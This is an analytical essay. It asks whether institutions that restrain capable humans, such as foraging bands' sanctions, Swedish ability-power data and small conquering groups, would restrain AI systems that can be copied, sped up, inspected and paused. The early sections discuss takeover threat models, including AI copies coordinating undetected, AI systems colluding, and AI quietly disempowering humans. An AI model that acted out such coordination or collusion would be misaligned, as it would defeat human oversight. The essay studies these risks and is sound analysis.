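# Can institutions restrain a highly capable minority? Human societies and software societies compared

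## The question, and what makes a software society different

Some people plan, persuade and calculate far better than others, but most of them hold no great power. Laws, rivals and the need for other people's help limit what they can take. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer from this that institutions may also restrain AI systems more capable than any living person. Unlike people, AI systems are computer programs that an operator can copy, speed up, inspect and edit, so whether the inference holds depends on how each restraint works.

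In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The person who had asked him for a definition replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel accepted the objection. If intelligence simply means power, then Stalin had more of it than anyone who ever lived. Intelligence in the sense of skill with abstract ideas seems only weakly correlated with extreme power, perhaps more weakly than height is.

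Patel attributes power to authority and trust, which bring large numbers of people to work together. An American president is powerful because the government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate. AI companies train their systems on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel sees no strong link between getting better at those tasks and gaining power, so AI may not become more powerful as it becomes more intelligent. He does not deny that a program could have a politician's skills and drives. He still expects AI to shift power, because he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways. He cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that IQ matters much more to the fortunes of nations than to the incomes of individuals.

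The power Patel describes is *granted power*, which exists because other people or a system recognise an office, title, account or password. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* borrows the term from the novelist Patrick Rothfuss, who contrasts it with inherent power, which is part of the person who has it. A companion essay, *On the Aesthetic of Wizard Power*, gives examples including a bank account, a good reputation, the birthright to succeed a king and the pass-code to a nuclear arsenal. The pass-code differs from the others because a computer that checks only the code will accept it from a thief, whereas a reputation lasts only as long as other people believe in it.

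### The reply about copies

A reader of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that AI systems do not have to recruit collaborators as people do, because the number of running instances of a model depends on the available computing power. Suppose that a model far more capable than people, with goals of its own, runs as thousands of copies that differ only in their immediate context. The reader thought it likely that the copies would find effective ways to pursue their collective goals, and that humans would struggle to prevent or even detect this. Among people, the physicist lacks social sense and the politician has little idea of what physics could do for him, so power goes to whoever can direct people with different talents. One AI might have both kinds of ability. Another reader argued that such a system would not need people at all, since it could start new instances of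 itself for each part of a job.

This accepts Patel's premise that power comes from collaboration. It denies that the collaborators must be people who can refuse.

Patel had supplied much of the case himself in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive. Such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, in which employees want things their employer does not, and the copies would pass what they learned back to a central model with almost nothing lost. Patel was only 25 per cent sure that this sketch was roughly right. He also expected the principal-agent problem to get worse between the AI systems running the firm, which would have complete information, and the shareholders outside, who would know as little as they do now. If the sketch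 is right, copying makes the firm more united but leaves shareholders less able to act as a check on its managers.

Still, the forum reader assumed that the copies want the same things and that these differ from what people want, and neither assumption follows from the copying alone.

### Three questions in one

Patel's argument combines two questions that have separate answers. The first is whether the most able people rule, which the record of human societies can settle fairly well. The second is whether institutions stop them from ruling, which is a question about causes. Physicists may stay out of government because they prefer physics, in which case their absence is not evidence that constitutions are strong. Or the differences in ability among people may be too small for anyone to do without the rest. One of Patel's readers suggested that a better comparison for a very advanced AI is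 between people and lions, where the outcome isn't explained by any institution among the lions.

Even if institutions are the reason the most capable people do not rule, the same checks might not hold in software. A check might work among people only because a would-be tyrant needs soldiers, who can desert. It would fail against a ruler who can manufacture loyal soldiers. Other checks might work badly among people because nobody can see what an official is planning, but work better in software if supervisors can read the official's memory.

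### Terms

An *institution* is a lasting set of rules and roles, with some means of enforcing them. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* treats social institutions as a kind of technology that coordinates how individuals gather information and make decisions. This view is useful, but rules can restrain the strong only if someone or something enforces them. An *institutional check* is an arrangement that lets others stop, correct or remove someone who holds power. Examples include elections, court orders and an off switch controlled by the right people.

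A *capable minority* is a small group that outperforms everyone else at most of the tasks by which people or programs win power, such as planning, persuasion and technical work. Physicists, Patel's best-known example, are not a capable minority in this sense, since nobody supposes that they are also the best at persuasion. They are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. His critics worry about a system that combines a physicist's abilities with a politician's.

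A *software society* is a society whose members are programs and whose rules are enforced wholly or mostly by programs. In a *mixed society*, humans and software agents live under the same institutions. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal rather than only answering questions. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for a society of agents. Each agent must have an objective that it can pursue even against the others or against the system. The agents must share rules, with consequences for breaking them. They must make their own decisions, and there must be many of them, interacting over a long period. A team of programs that plans, writes and reviews code does not meet this standard, because its members exist only to serve one common task.

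By this standard, thousands of copies with a single aim are a hive mind, not a society. The looser definition rightly includes them, because they are the case the forum reader feared. Lee and colleagues also show why copies need not form a hive. Traders in a market may all have the goal of maximising their own profit, which makes them rivals. Two copies of a program will likewise compete if each works for its own benefit, but they will cooperate if both want the same state of the world.

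### Six properties of software

| Property | What the operator of a program can do | Nearest counterpart among people |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Start more instances with the same abilities and aims | Training a successor over many years |
| Speed | Run the program faster on more or better hardware | Longer hours, more staff |
| Editing | Change the program's abilities, memories or aims from outside | Education, persuasion, threats |
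| Inspection | Read the stored program and record its messages | Testimony, searches, surveillance |
| Pausing | Stop the program, resume it later, or restore an earlier state | Suspension from office, prison |
| Enforcement by code | Build a system that will not carry out a forbidden action | Police and courts, which mostly act afterwards |

Holden Karnofsky's thought experiment in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (Cold Takes) shows most of these in extreme form. He imagines detailed computer simulations of particular people, who think and react just as the originals would. An operator could duplicate them, run them much faster than a human brain, or make temporary copies that work at high speed and then retire at a slow speed.

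*Copies* are separately running instances of the same program. They start with the same abilities and aims but may diverge as their experiences differ. In a 2025 essay, Patel describes how a firm could duplicate a whole team that works well together and assign it to a thousand projects at once. Computing power limits the number of copies, so whoever controls the hardware in a software society also has some control over the size of its population.

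Speed matters because most human checks run on a schedule. Courts sit on certain days, and auditors come once a year. Rules written for programs have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues warn that a turn-taking rule that works for a few agents may fail among many, as some learn to flood the channel and get in ahead of the rest.

A developer can read and change any of the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a modern AI model behaves, but may not know what they mean or what a change will do. How readable a software society is also depends on how its builders design it. Patel's automated firms exchange internal representations directly, without putting them into words, so a human supervisor would have records of everything but could read very little of them.

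*Administrator control* is the ability to change, pause or delete whatever runs on a computer system, including its rules. A paused program does nothing, whereas a prisoner still thinks and may keep plotting. Control over the rules is troubling because an administrator may need only the right account to abolish one, while human rulers must get other people to go along with abolishing a law.

Enforcement by code can prevent an act that a human law would punish, and it can outlast the people who wanted it. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes a virtual community whose software resets everything, including the inhabitants, to an earlier state if a specified feature changes, such as who is in power or which religion dominates. He finds this disturbing because it could keep an authoritarian regime in power for a very long time. The same device could protect particular human rights permanently.

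Many features of a software society already exist. Companies run many instances of one model, retrain them, log what they do and shut them off. Agents also meet on shared platforms such as Moltbook, a social network where large numbers of AI agents post, comment and vote. Lee and colleagues count Moltbook as strong on scale, but outsiders cannot tell from the public record how much the agents decide for themselves and how much their users prompt them. Another project simulated 10,000 agents, though with cooperative goals and rules that the designers had fixed. Lee and colleagues conclude that no AI agent society meets their full definition yet.

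Self-governing societies made only of AIs are therefore hypothetical. So are emulated human brains, which Karnofsky thinks are impossible today but will probably be possible someday. He assumes that digital people would be conscious and have human rights, which complicates the table. If he is right about the rights, pausing or editing a digital person against her will would look much like imprisonment or assault, and a decent society would give up some of the checks that software makes possible.

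### Grace's doubts about intelligence, and the objections

Katja Grace questioned the link between intelligence and power four years before Patel. Her August 2022 post for AI Impacts, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looks for gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human existence (an existential risk, or "x-risk"). One gap it proposes is the step from "abler than any human" to "able to overpower humanity".

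Grace argues that humans are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can get drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician. We should therefore not expect an entity somewhat smarter than one person to match what a society can do. It would have to draw on society's shared discoveries like everyone else, and how much it could draw would depend on whether people employed it, paid it or listened to it. People might decline to do any of these, and they have a reason to, since they cannot tell what an AI system's values are.

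Grace also doubts that intelligence beats other advantages in general. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. She distinguishes the claim that whoever has more control now will gain still more from the claim that whoever has more intelligence will gain control, even from a rival who starts with more money and allies. She knows of no reason to believe the second claim.

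Grace uses chess to answer the objection that people are too alike for such comparisons to show anything. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, about 2,000 points separate the best human players from the worst. Rough guesses she found online put an amateur 400 to 2,800 points above someone moving at random. The human range is therefore wide compared with the space below it. But the danger comes from ability above the human range, and Grace only guesses that many tasks have a lot of room there.

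Grace's other comparison is with corporations, which have goals that differ somewhat from human goals and abilities far beyond any individual's. If "corporation" replaces "AI" in the argument for AI doom, the argument seems to prove that corporations will destroy us, which few people believe. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that a corporation has a fairly small number of members, who only partly share its aims and find it very hard to coordinate. This is a good reply, because copying an AI might remove all three limits, but it depends on the assumption that the copies will work together.

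Grace concedes that AI systems would probably easily outdo humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. She also says that the outcome depends on the total amount of AI thinking. In her view, AI systems that together amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but not overwhelmingly likely.

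Jenner and Treutlein's main objection is that "somewhat more capable than a human" is the wrong level of capability to consider. People will keep building stronger systems, partly because competition makes tasks harder. Winning an election against an opponent who uses a powerful AI, for example, takes a more powerful one. They argue that at some level of capability, the systems will be able to overpower everyone. A reader answered that this level will rise as people get better at controlling AI and set some systems to watch others. The reader pointed out that weapons have made a single soldier vastly more dangerous over the centuries, yet no single soldier can seize even a small city. Coups need many people, and they often fail because the plotters cannot trust each other. The reader's main question was therefore whether AI systems would collude by default.

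One co-author conceded that their response had not dealt with this well. He thought collusion was fairly likely at some point, but he also had a worry that does not depend on it. AI systems might work within the existing order and break no law that anyone notices. Humans would still own the economy on paper, but would find it harder and harder to get what they wanted from it.

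## How far ability brings power among people

Patel's premise that intelligence has little to do with power among people can be partly tested. For decades, Sweden and Finland conscripted most of their young men and tested their intelligence, usually at about age 18. Researchers have matched the scores with the men's later incomes and the offices they held. Because the tests usually came first, a high position is unlikely to have caused a high score. The records include almost no women.

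In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched the Swedish army's test records for men born between 1951 and 1980 to the party lists for municipal and national elections from 1982 to 2010, which name losing candidates as well as winners. The army gave each recruit a cognitive score from 1 to 9, where one point is about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, someone one standard deviation above the average outscores about 84 per cent of people. Psychologists then interviewed the men who scored 5 or more and gave them a separate leadership score based on their maturity, energy and emotional stability.

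Economic models had predicted that politics would attract the less able, because able people give up better careers to enter it. Dal Bó and colleagues found the opposite. The average mayor scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test, and the average member of parliament 0.84, which puts him at roughly the 80th percentile. Candidates who failed to win a council seat scored lower than those who won one. Family background explains only a little of this, since elected politicians also outscored their own siblings, by 70 per cent of their lead over the population. So Swedish parties do not hold able people down. They promote them, though not in strict order of ability, as the scores of men in other occupations in 2011 make plain. (The average for all men is 5.1 on the cognitive scale and 5.3 on the leadership scale.)

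| Men in Sweden | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Test scores alone do not determine who governs Sweden. Doctors scored about half a standard deviation above members of parliament, and the sample included about ninety doctors for every parliamentarian. Mayors scored slightly lower than members of parliament, even though Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member.

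### Ability among the highest earners

Income is a poor measure of power, but it varies across the whole population and the tax authorities record it. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Over most of the range, higher earners had clearly higher scores. Above about €60,000 a year, average scores levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men who earned slightly less.

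Keuschnigg and colleagues suspect that family advantages and luck explain why cognitive ability plateaus among top earners. The part about luck builds on a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu, which Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains step by step. Each simulated person has a fixed level of skill and goes through a series of trials in which each success makes the next more likely. When this feedback is strong, the people with the most successes are less skilled on average than those with slightly fewer. Extremely skilled people are rare and succeed in most of their trials anyway, so a lucky start helps them little. Moderately skilled people are so common that the few with a lucky start outnumber the extremely skilled at the top. The curve in the Swedish data looks like the model's, though other processes could produce the same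 shape.

Similarly, differences in occupational prestige among accountants, doctors, professors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to cognitive ability, according to Linköping University (2023). This is compatible with the doctors' high scores in the table, because they have no matching lead in prestige.

The economist Marko Terviö soon tried the same comparison on Finnish conscripts, using their average earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, and could not reproduce the plateau. His paper, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), is a first draft that he marked "very preliminary". His curve matches the Swedish one closely up to the highest-earning tenth and then gets steeper. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings ranked on average 8 percentile points higher in cognitive ability than men at the 80th, and men in the top percentile ranked another 12 points higher.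 Statistics Finland had replaced the very highest wages with a single figure, which would tend to hide a steep rise rather than create one.

Terviö calls the difference between the two countries' results a mystery, because he can think of no economic mechanism that would make the countries so different. Their tax systems may separate wages from capital income differently, which would matter most among the rich. Future top earners in Sweden may also have taken the test less seriously.

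The two studies disagree about how steeply ability rises with earnings at the top, but much less about how able the top earners are. Even in Finland, men in the top percentile of earnings had an average rank of only about 80 out of 100 on the cognitive test, and 29 per cent of them were in its highest band. In both countries, high earners are cleverer than most people, but most of them are not among the cleverest. The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautioned that the Swedish study covers only cognitive skills, in men from a single country. A test of persuasiveness might have given a different curve.

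### Chief executives

*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, covers some of the missing abilities. It studies 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies between 2004 and 2010. Besides cognitive ability, it includes height and a score from an interview with a psychologist, which it calls noncognitive ability. The median head of a large company (assets above $1.3 billion) outscored 83 per cent of men in cognitive ability and 92 per cent in noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74 per cent.

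Adams and colleagues then estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive. Noncognitive ability received 58 per cent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. An extra centimetre of height counted about as much as 0.9 IQ points. The median chief executive of a large company ranked above 95 per cent of men on this combined measure and above 99.9 per cent in income. He earned about twelve times the population average, and almost ten times the average after statistical adjustment for the three traits.

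More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company. Some became doctors or professors, perhaps by preference. But about 18,000 had gone into management, more than a hundred for every man who ran a large company, and preference alone cannot explain why they did not get to the top. There is also no evidence in the data that an institution restrained them. There are so few top posts that nearly all of these managers would miss out even if the selection were perfectly fair.

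Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient for the top jobs. "Necessary" is too strong for cognitive ability alone, since 31 per cent of large-company chiefs scored 6 or lower on it, as did three-quarters of all men. The combined measure is more relevant to a capable minority, whose advantage goes beyond solving puzzles. Judging by intelligence tests alone probably underestimates how much this wider ability contributes to power.

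### Leaders who are too clever for their followers

Outside Scandinavia, the evidence comes mostly from psychologists' studies of leadership. *Intelligence and leadership* (2004), a meta-analysis by Judge, Colbert and Ilies, pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. The figure rises to 0.27 after a correction for range restriction, the tendency of a correlation to shrink when the people in a sample are too alike. Leadership was more closely related to how intelligent other people thought someone was than to that person's score on a written test. Seeming intelligent may help more than being intelligent, or people may assume that whoever is in charge is intelligent.

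These figures rest on the assumption that each additional point of intelligence helps equally. The psychologist Dean Simonton proposed in 1985 that more intelligence helps up to a point and then does harm. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested his theory.

Simonton assumes that a leader can influence people who are less intelligent than he is, but only if they can follow him, and that they stop following him once the gap exceeds about one standard deviation. People more intelligent than the leader will criticise him. His influence is therefore the share of the group that is below him but within reach, minus the share that is above him. If Φ(z) is the share of the group scoring below a leader who is z standard deviations above its average, his influence is

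[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)] = 2Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − 1.

The leader's net support peaks at about 19 per cent of the group, when z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. At three standard deviations it is only 2 per cent, because hardly anyone is close enough to him in ability to understand him. The optimum is relative to the group, so a cleverer group will accept a cleverer leader.

Antonakis and colleagues gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers and asked their bosses, peers and subordinates to rate their leadership. Ratings were highest for managers with an IQ of about 120. The theory had predicted a peak at about 124 for this sample, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also cite an earlier psychologist's view that people prefer leaders they can understand, even if those leaders govern badly.

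The result fits the theory well, but it comes from ratings of how managers behave, not measures of what they control, and a sample of 379 cannot include many people with an IQ far above 140. The theory also assumes that clever leaders do not simplify what they say, because listeners would find that condescending or unsophisticated. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that if a leader could simplify his message and still win over everybody, the penalty would disappear and more intelligence would always help, though by less and less. A speaker who could address each listener separately, at that listener's level, would nearly meet this condition.

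### What a correlation of 0.3 implies

Suppose that ability and power both follow a bell curve and that the correlation between them is 0.3, a little above the corrected estimate from the meta-analysis. About one person in 30,000 is more than four standard deviations above the average in power. To find the expected ability of someone at that level, multiply the power by the correlation:

0.3 × 4 = 1.2 standard deviations.

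Roughly one person in nine is more able than the typical ruler, so a country of ten million would have more than a million such people.

Individual rulers' abilities would be scattered around +1.2, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. Someone at +4 in power would have about a one in 600 chance of also being at +4 or above in ability. That is about fifty times the chance for a person picked at random, so ability helps a great deal, but the combination is still rare. Likewise, a person at +4 in ability can expect power of only +1.2.

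Sweden's parliament allows a rough check. It has 349 members in a population of about ten million, or one person in nearly 30,000. If they were the 349 most powerful people in the country, their lead of 0.84 in cognitive ability would imply a correlation of 0.84 ÷ 4, or 0.21. That assumption is false, because ministers, mayors and the owners of large companies have more power than many backbenchers, but the result is close to what the leadership studies found.

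### Why this says little about a much larger gap

A correlation between ability and power describes only the people in the sample. It reflects how much their differences in ability matter relative to other differences, such as family, luck, ambition and when a post fell vacant. When people are nearly alike in ability, the other differences will dominate. Similarly, age predicts very little about who is in charge among people in their forties, but that doesn't mean a four-year-old could compete with them.

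Louis XIV became king of France at the age of four. His mother and Cardinal Mazarin governed for him until he took over in 1661, at 22. The case supports both sides of the argument. Adults exercised nearly all of the boy's power for as long as they were much more capable than he was. But the institution of monarchy protected his title until he grew up, because other adults, as capable as the regents, had reasons to defend that institution.

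The same weak correlation cannot reliably predict the power of an agent far more able than any human, because an IQ score ranks people against other people and a score 20 standard deviations above the mean has no clear meaning. If each standard deviation of ability added 0.3 standard deviations of power without limit, an agent with that score would have an expected power 6 standard deviations above the mean. Only one person in a billion has that much power, or about eight people alive today. But beyond the human range the relationship might flatten, as it does among Swedish earners, steepen, as it does among Finnish ones, or turn downwards, as Simonton's theory predicts for leaders whom nobody understands.

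The human evidence therefore supports Patel's claim that the most capable people do not reliably rule, but it does not establish that a system with ability far outside the human range would fail to rule.

### The ability of groups

Garett Jones's claim, which Patel cites, is about groups. His book *Hive Mind* (2015) reports that within a country, one additional IQ point goes with about 1 per cent higher wages, while between countries, one additional point in the national average goes with about 6 per cent higher output per person. Jones attributes the difference to benefits that spill over to other people. People who score higher tend to save more, which gives their neighbours more capital. They also cooperate more in experimental games played repeatedly with the same people. In work where one mistake ruins the product, each careful worker makes the others more valuable.

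The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Many national averages come from small, unrepresentative samples. Richer countries also have better schools and healthier children, both of which raise test scores, so wealth causes some of the ability that is supposed to explain it.

If Jones is even partly right, most of the benefit of being clever goes to other people in the same society, which helps to explain why clever individuals gain so little power from it. A group that shared none of its knowledge, weapons or decisions with outsiders would keep more of the benefit. Some small groups like that have taken control of large societies.

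### Small groups that conquered large societies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, surrendered to him. He had horses, steel weapons, cannon and, for the final siege, armed ships that his men built for the lake around the city. His skill also helped. When the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force to arrest him, he defeated it and persuaded its soldiers to join him. Even so, the Aztecs drove him out of the city in 1520 and killed many of his men. Smallpox then killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor. The Spaniards led the siege in 1521, but most of the troops were Tlaxcalans and other Mexican peoples, tens of thousands of them, who had their own grievances against Aztec rule.

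Francisco Pizarro had only 168 men when he seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532, with an Inca army of tens of thousands nearby. Surprise, horses and steel won that day, and weapons explain more of this conquest than of the one in Mexico. The Spanish had their opportunity because an epidemic, perhaps smallpox, had killed the previous emperor, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, then fought on the Spanish side. Pizarro also knew how Cortés had taken the Aztec ruler hostage. This advantage came from knowledge shared by an earlier expedition, so it doesn't show that he was cleverer than Atahualpa.

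Neither Cortés nor the Pizarros kept what they had won. The Spanish Crown took the government of Mexico away from Cortés within a few years. In Peru, Pizarro's half-brother Gonzalo rebelled in the 1540s, and the king sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, with hardly any soldiers but with authority to grant pardons and rewards. The Pizarros had overthrown an empire of millions, but most of Gonzalo's army still recognised the distant Spanish government and deserted to the priest, who had Gonzalo executed.

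The East India Company, a trading company, won control of Bengal in India at the Battle of Plassey in 1757, with about 3,000 men against some 50,000. Its infantry was well drilled, but it won mainly because the ruler's general, Mir Jafar, had agreed with the Company and Bengali bankers to change sides, and he kept his troops out of the fighting. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whom the Company had defeated the year before, granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company had extorted this power, but it was still granted, and the taxes paid for an army that had grown to around 200,000 men, most of them Indian, by the early nineteenth century. The Company's real advantage was its organisation and credit, which let it pay soldiers regularly when its rivals often could not.

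The Mamluks of Egypt took power from inside the state. They were slave soldiers, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, whom the sultans bought as boys and trained as elite cavalry. In 1250 they killed the sultan and took the throne, and they ruled until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517. Disease and foreign allies contributed little to their rise. Their ability mattered, since selection and years of training had made them the best soldiers in the country, but so did their position. The sultan had armed them and kept them close because he trusted slaves without local families more than he trusted free men. Of all these conquerors, they most resemble a trained software agent with access to the systems it might take over.

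### Successful minorities without power

Other groups succeeded in business or the professions but could not protect themselves. People of South Asian origin owned much of Uganda's commerce when Idi Amin ordered them out in 1972 with ninety days' notice. Tens of thousands left, and most lost their property. Ethnic Chinese, a few per cent of Indonesia's population, owned many of its largest firms under President Suharto. His government closed their schools and kept them out of nearly all senior posts in the army and the state, and in May 1998 mobs attacked their shops and homes. Jews made up less than 1 per cent of Germany's population in 1933 but included many of its leading scientists and doctors. The Nazi government forced them out of public posts within months, and later murdered those it could reach.

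It is hard to say how much of the earlier success was due to ability. Family firms that trust each other with credit have an advantage in trade regardless of their members' ability. Colonial law also mattered. The British made it difficult for Asians in Uganda to own farmland, which pushed them towards shops and cotton processing, and the Dutch sold Chinese merchants the right to collect taxes in the Indies.

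Their political weakness is easier to explain. They were few and easy to identify, they had no armed force, and the state decided who counted as a citizen. Skill at trade or medicine does not make people good at commanding troops or winning elections, so none of these groups was a capable minority in the full sense. Their usefulness did not protect them either. The prospect of economic loss did not stop Amin from ordering the expulsion, and Uganda's economy shrank badly afterwards.

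### Why the cases give no success rate

Cortés is well known because he won. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander he defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and the same kinds of weapons and horses. He died three years later without having conquered anything. The East India Company first attacked the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, and had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine. The Ottoman sultans kept an elite corps of slave soldiers, the Janissaries, who deposed several sultans but never replaced the dynasty.

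The persecuted minorities are just as unrepresentative, because historians write more about expulsions than about prosperous communities that nobody persecuted. Estimating how often a small group with a large advantage takes over would require a list of all such groups, including those that never tried, and nobody has one. The conquests prove only that a few hundred people can bring down a state of millions when disease or civil war has weakened it and many of its subjects are willing to help.

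## How weaker members together restrain a stronger one

The peoples of Mexico could probably have destroyed Cortés's few hundred men if they had combined against them, but tens of thousands fought on his side. Weaker parties can use their numbers to restrain a stronger one only if they join forces, so it matters what conditions give them reason to.

### Equal enough to be dangerous

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are equal partly because they can join forces. One man may be stronger or quicker than another, but the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body, because prudence is only experience, and people gain it equally when they spend equal time on the same things. He thought this equality makes people fear one another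 rather than keeping the peace, which is why they need a sovereign.

*Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* similarly argues that once prehistoric people carried clubs and stones, anyone could badly hurt anyone else, so nobody could impose his will without gathering enough supporters.

Both arguments depend on human bodies and human time. A program that runs a hundred times faster than a person gains more experience in the same year. It does not sleep, and an attacker may have to find every machine that stores it to destroy it.

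In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume considers a case without rough equality. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume says that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but he denies that justice would bind us towards them. They could own nothing that we did not choose to leave them. He thinks justice exists because it is useful, and the stronger side would have no use for it here.

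Hume says that Europeans' great superiority over Native Americans tempted them to see themselves in this position, and to throw off justice and even humanity. He also gives an example of weaker people dividing the strong. Men together have enough force to keep women in slavery, he writes, but women can commonly break up the men's alliance.

If some programs became far more capable than people, humans might be in the position of Hume's weak creatures. The programs could still treat people well, out of something like kindness or because a developer had trained them to. But people could not rely on the threat of retaliation to restrain the programs.

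### Foraging bands

The best-known evidence that the weak can rule the strong comes from small, nomadic hunter-gatherer bands. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that humans are as inclined to dominate each other as chimpanzees are, and that bands stay equal because their members jointly restrain anyone who tries to dominate them. He calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the weaker members together dominate the stronger ones.

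Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, a hunter who has killed a large animal is supposed to come home and say that he saw nothing much. The people who help him carry it complain that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. A !Kung healer explained to the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief, and that his pride will one day make him kill somebody. The owner of the first arrow that hit the animal has the right to hand out the meat. Hunters often trade arrows, so the best hunter may not be the one who hands out the meat from his own kill. !Kung men differ greatly in how much they kill, so these customs restrain hunters who really are more able as well as those who boast.

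Boehm lists sanctions that run from teasing to killing. The last column of the table gives rough counterparts in a software society.

| Sanction | A case that Boehm reports | Nearest counterpart among programs |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism and ridicule | The Hadza of Tanzania let a would-be chief know that he amused them | Publishing a record of an agent's conduct |
| Disobedience | The Arapaho left a chief his title but ignored his orders | Refusing an agent's requests |
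| Ostracism or expulsion | An Aranda group in Australia sent a man away for several weeks after he tried to usurp others' ritual rights | Blocking an agent's messages |
| Desertion or removal from office | Geronimo's Apache followers left him when his policies became almost suicidal | Moving to another platform, or cancelling an account's permissions |
| Execution | The Iliaura in Australia handed a quarrelsome man to another group's vengeance party | Deleting every stored version |

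The milder sanctions work because people want company and respect. A program might not be motivated by either, in which case ridicule would have no effect. Refusing its requests would still limit what it could do if it depended on the others' work.

Killing a bully is dangerous even for a large group. Whoever speaks up first may be the next victim, and the dead man's relatives may take revenge. To avoid revenge, bands often agree on the killing together and leave it to one of the man's own relatives. Hunting weapons make a surprise attack fairly safe. In passages from his 1993 article, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm adds that communities can readily kill a bully who has no bodyguards or loyal police.

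### How good the evidence is

The 1993 article surveyed 48 groups, according to Portside. For the book, Boehm enlarged the sample but did not draw it at random. He estimates he covered perhaps half the descriptions of such societies available in English or French, favouring the better ones. He had to read scores of them to find a few dozen usable reports. He admits that ordinary sampling methods would have made his results statistically invalid. He found executions on three continents and desertions on two. He thinks many of the execution stories came from the bands' oral traditions, because few anthropologists stayed long enough to see a crisis.

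Execution was only a small part of the violence. *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* cites a study of 22 killings among the !Kung that interpreted four as community action against violent or disruptive people.

Boehm reports one case that goes against his argument. In Greenland, a physically powerful shaman killed repeatedly, and his frightened band treated him with great respect. Boehm guesses that somebody eventually stopped him, or that Greenland was an exception, but the observers left too early to see what happened to the shaman. Boehm knows of no nomadic band in which a bully ruled for life or passed his power to a successor.

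That record is weaker than it sounds, because if a bully did win for good, later visitors would find a society with a chief and would not count it as an egalitarian band. Boehm himself says even one such case could help explain how some foragers became hierarchical. Hunter-gatherers who settled in villages and stored food, such as the Kwakiutl on North America's Pacific coast, sometimes had social classes and leaders with real authority. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* notes that archaeologists have found signs of slavery in the same region. *Whither dominance?* cites an argument by Singh and Glowacki that societies in recent prehistory were diverse, which would undermine Boehm's view that people lived as equals almost everywhere until about 12,000 years ago.

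Other anthropologists explain the equality of bands without any deliberate coalition. For example, nomads cannot carry much wealth, and sharing protects people against going hungry when food is scattered. Boehm replies that many egalitarian peoples are farmers or herders, and that not all of these explanations apply to them. The causes could work together, since a man who owns only what he can carry has little to offer potential supporters.

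The equality is also limited mainly to heads of households, most of them men, and many of them dominate their wives and children at home. A coalition that protects its members may leave everyone else unprotected.

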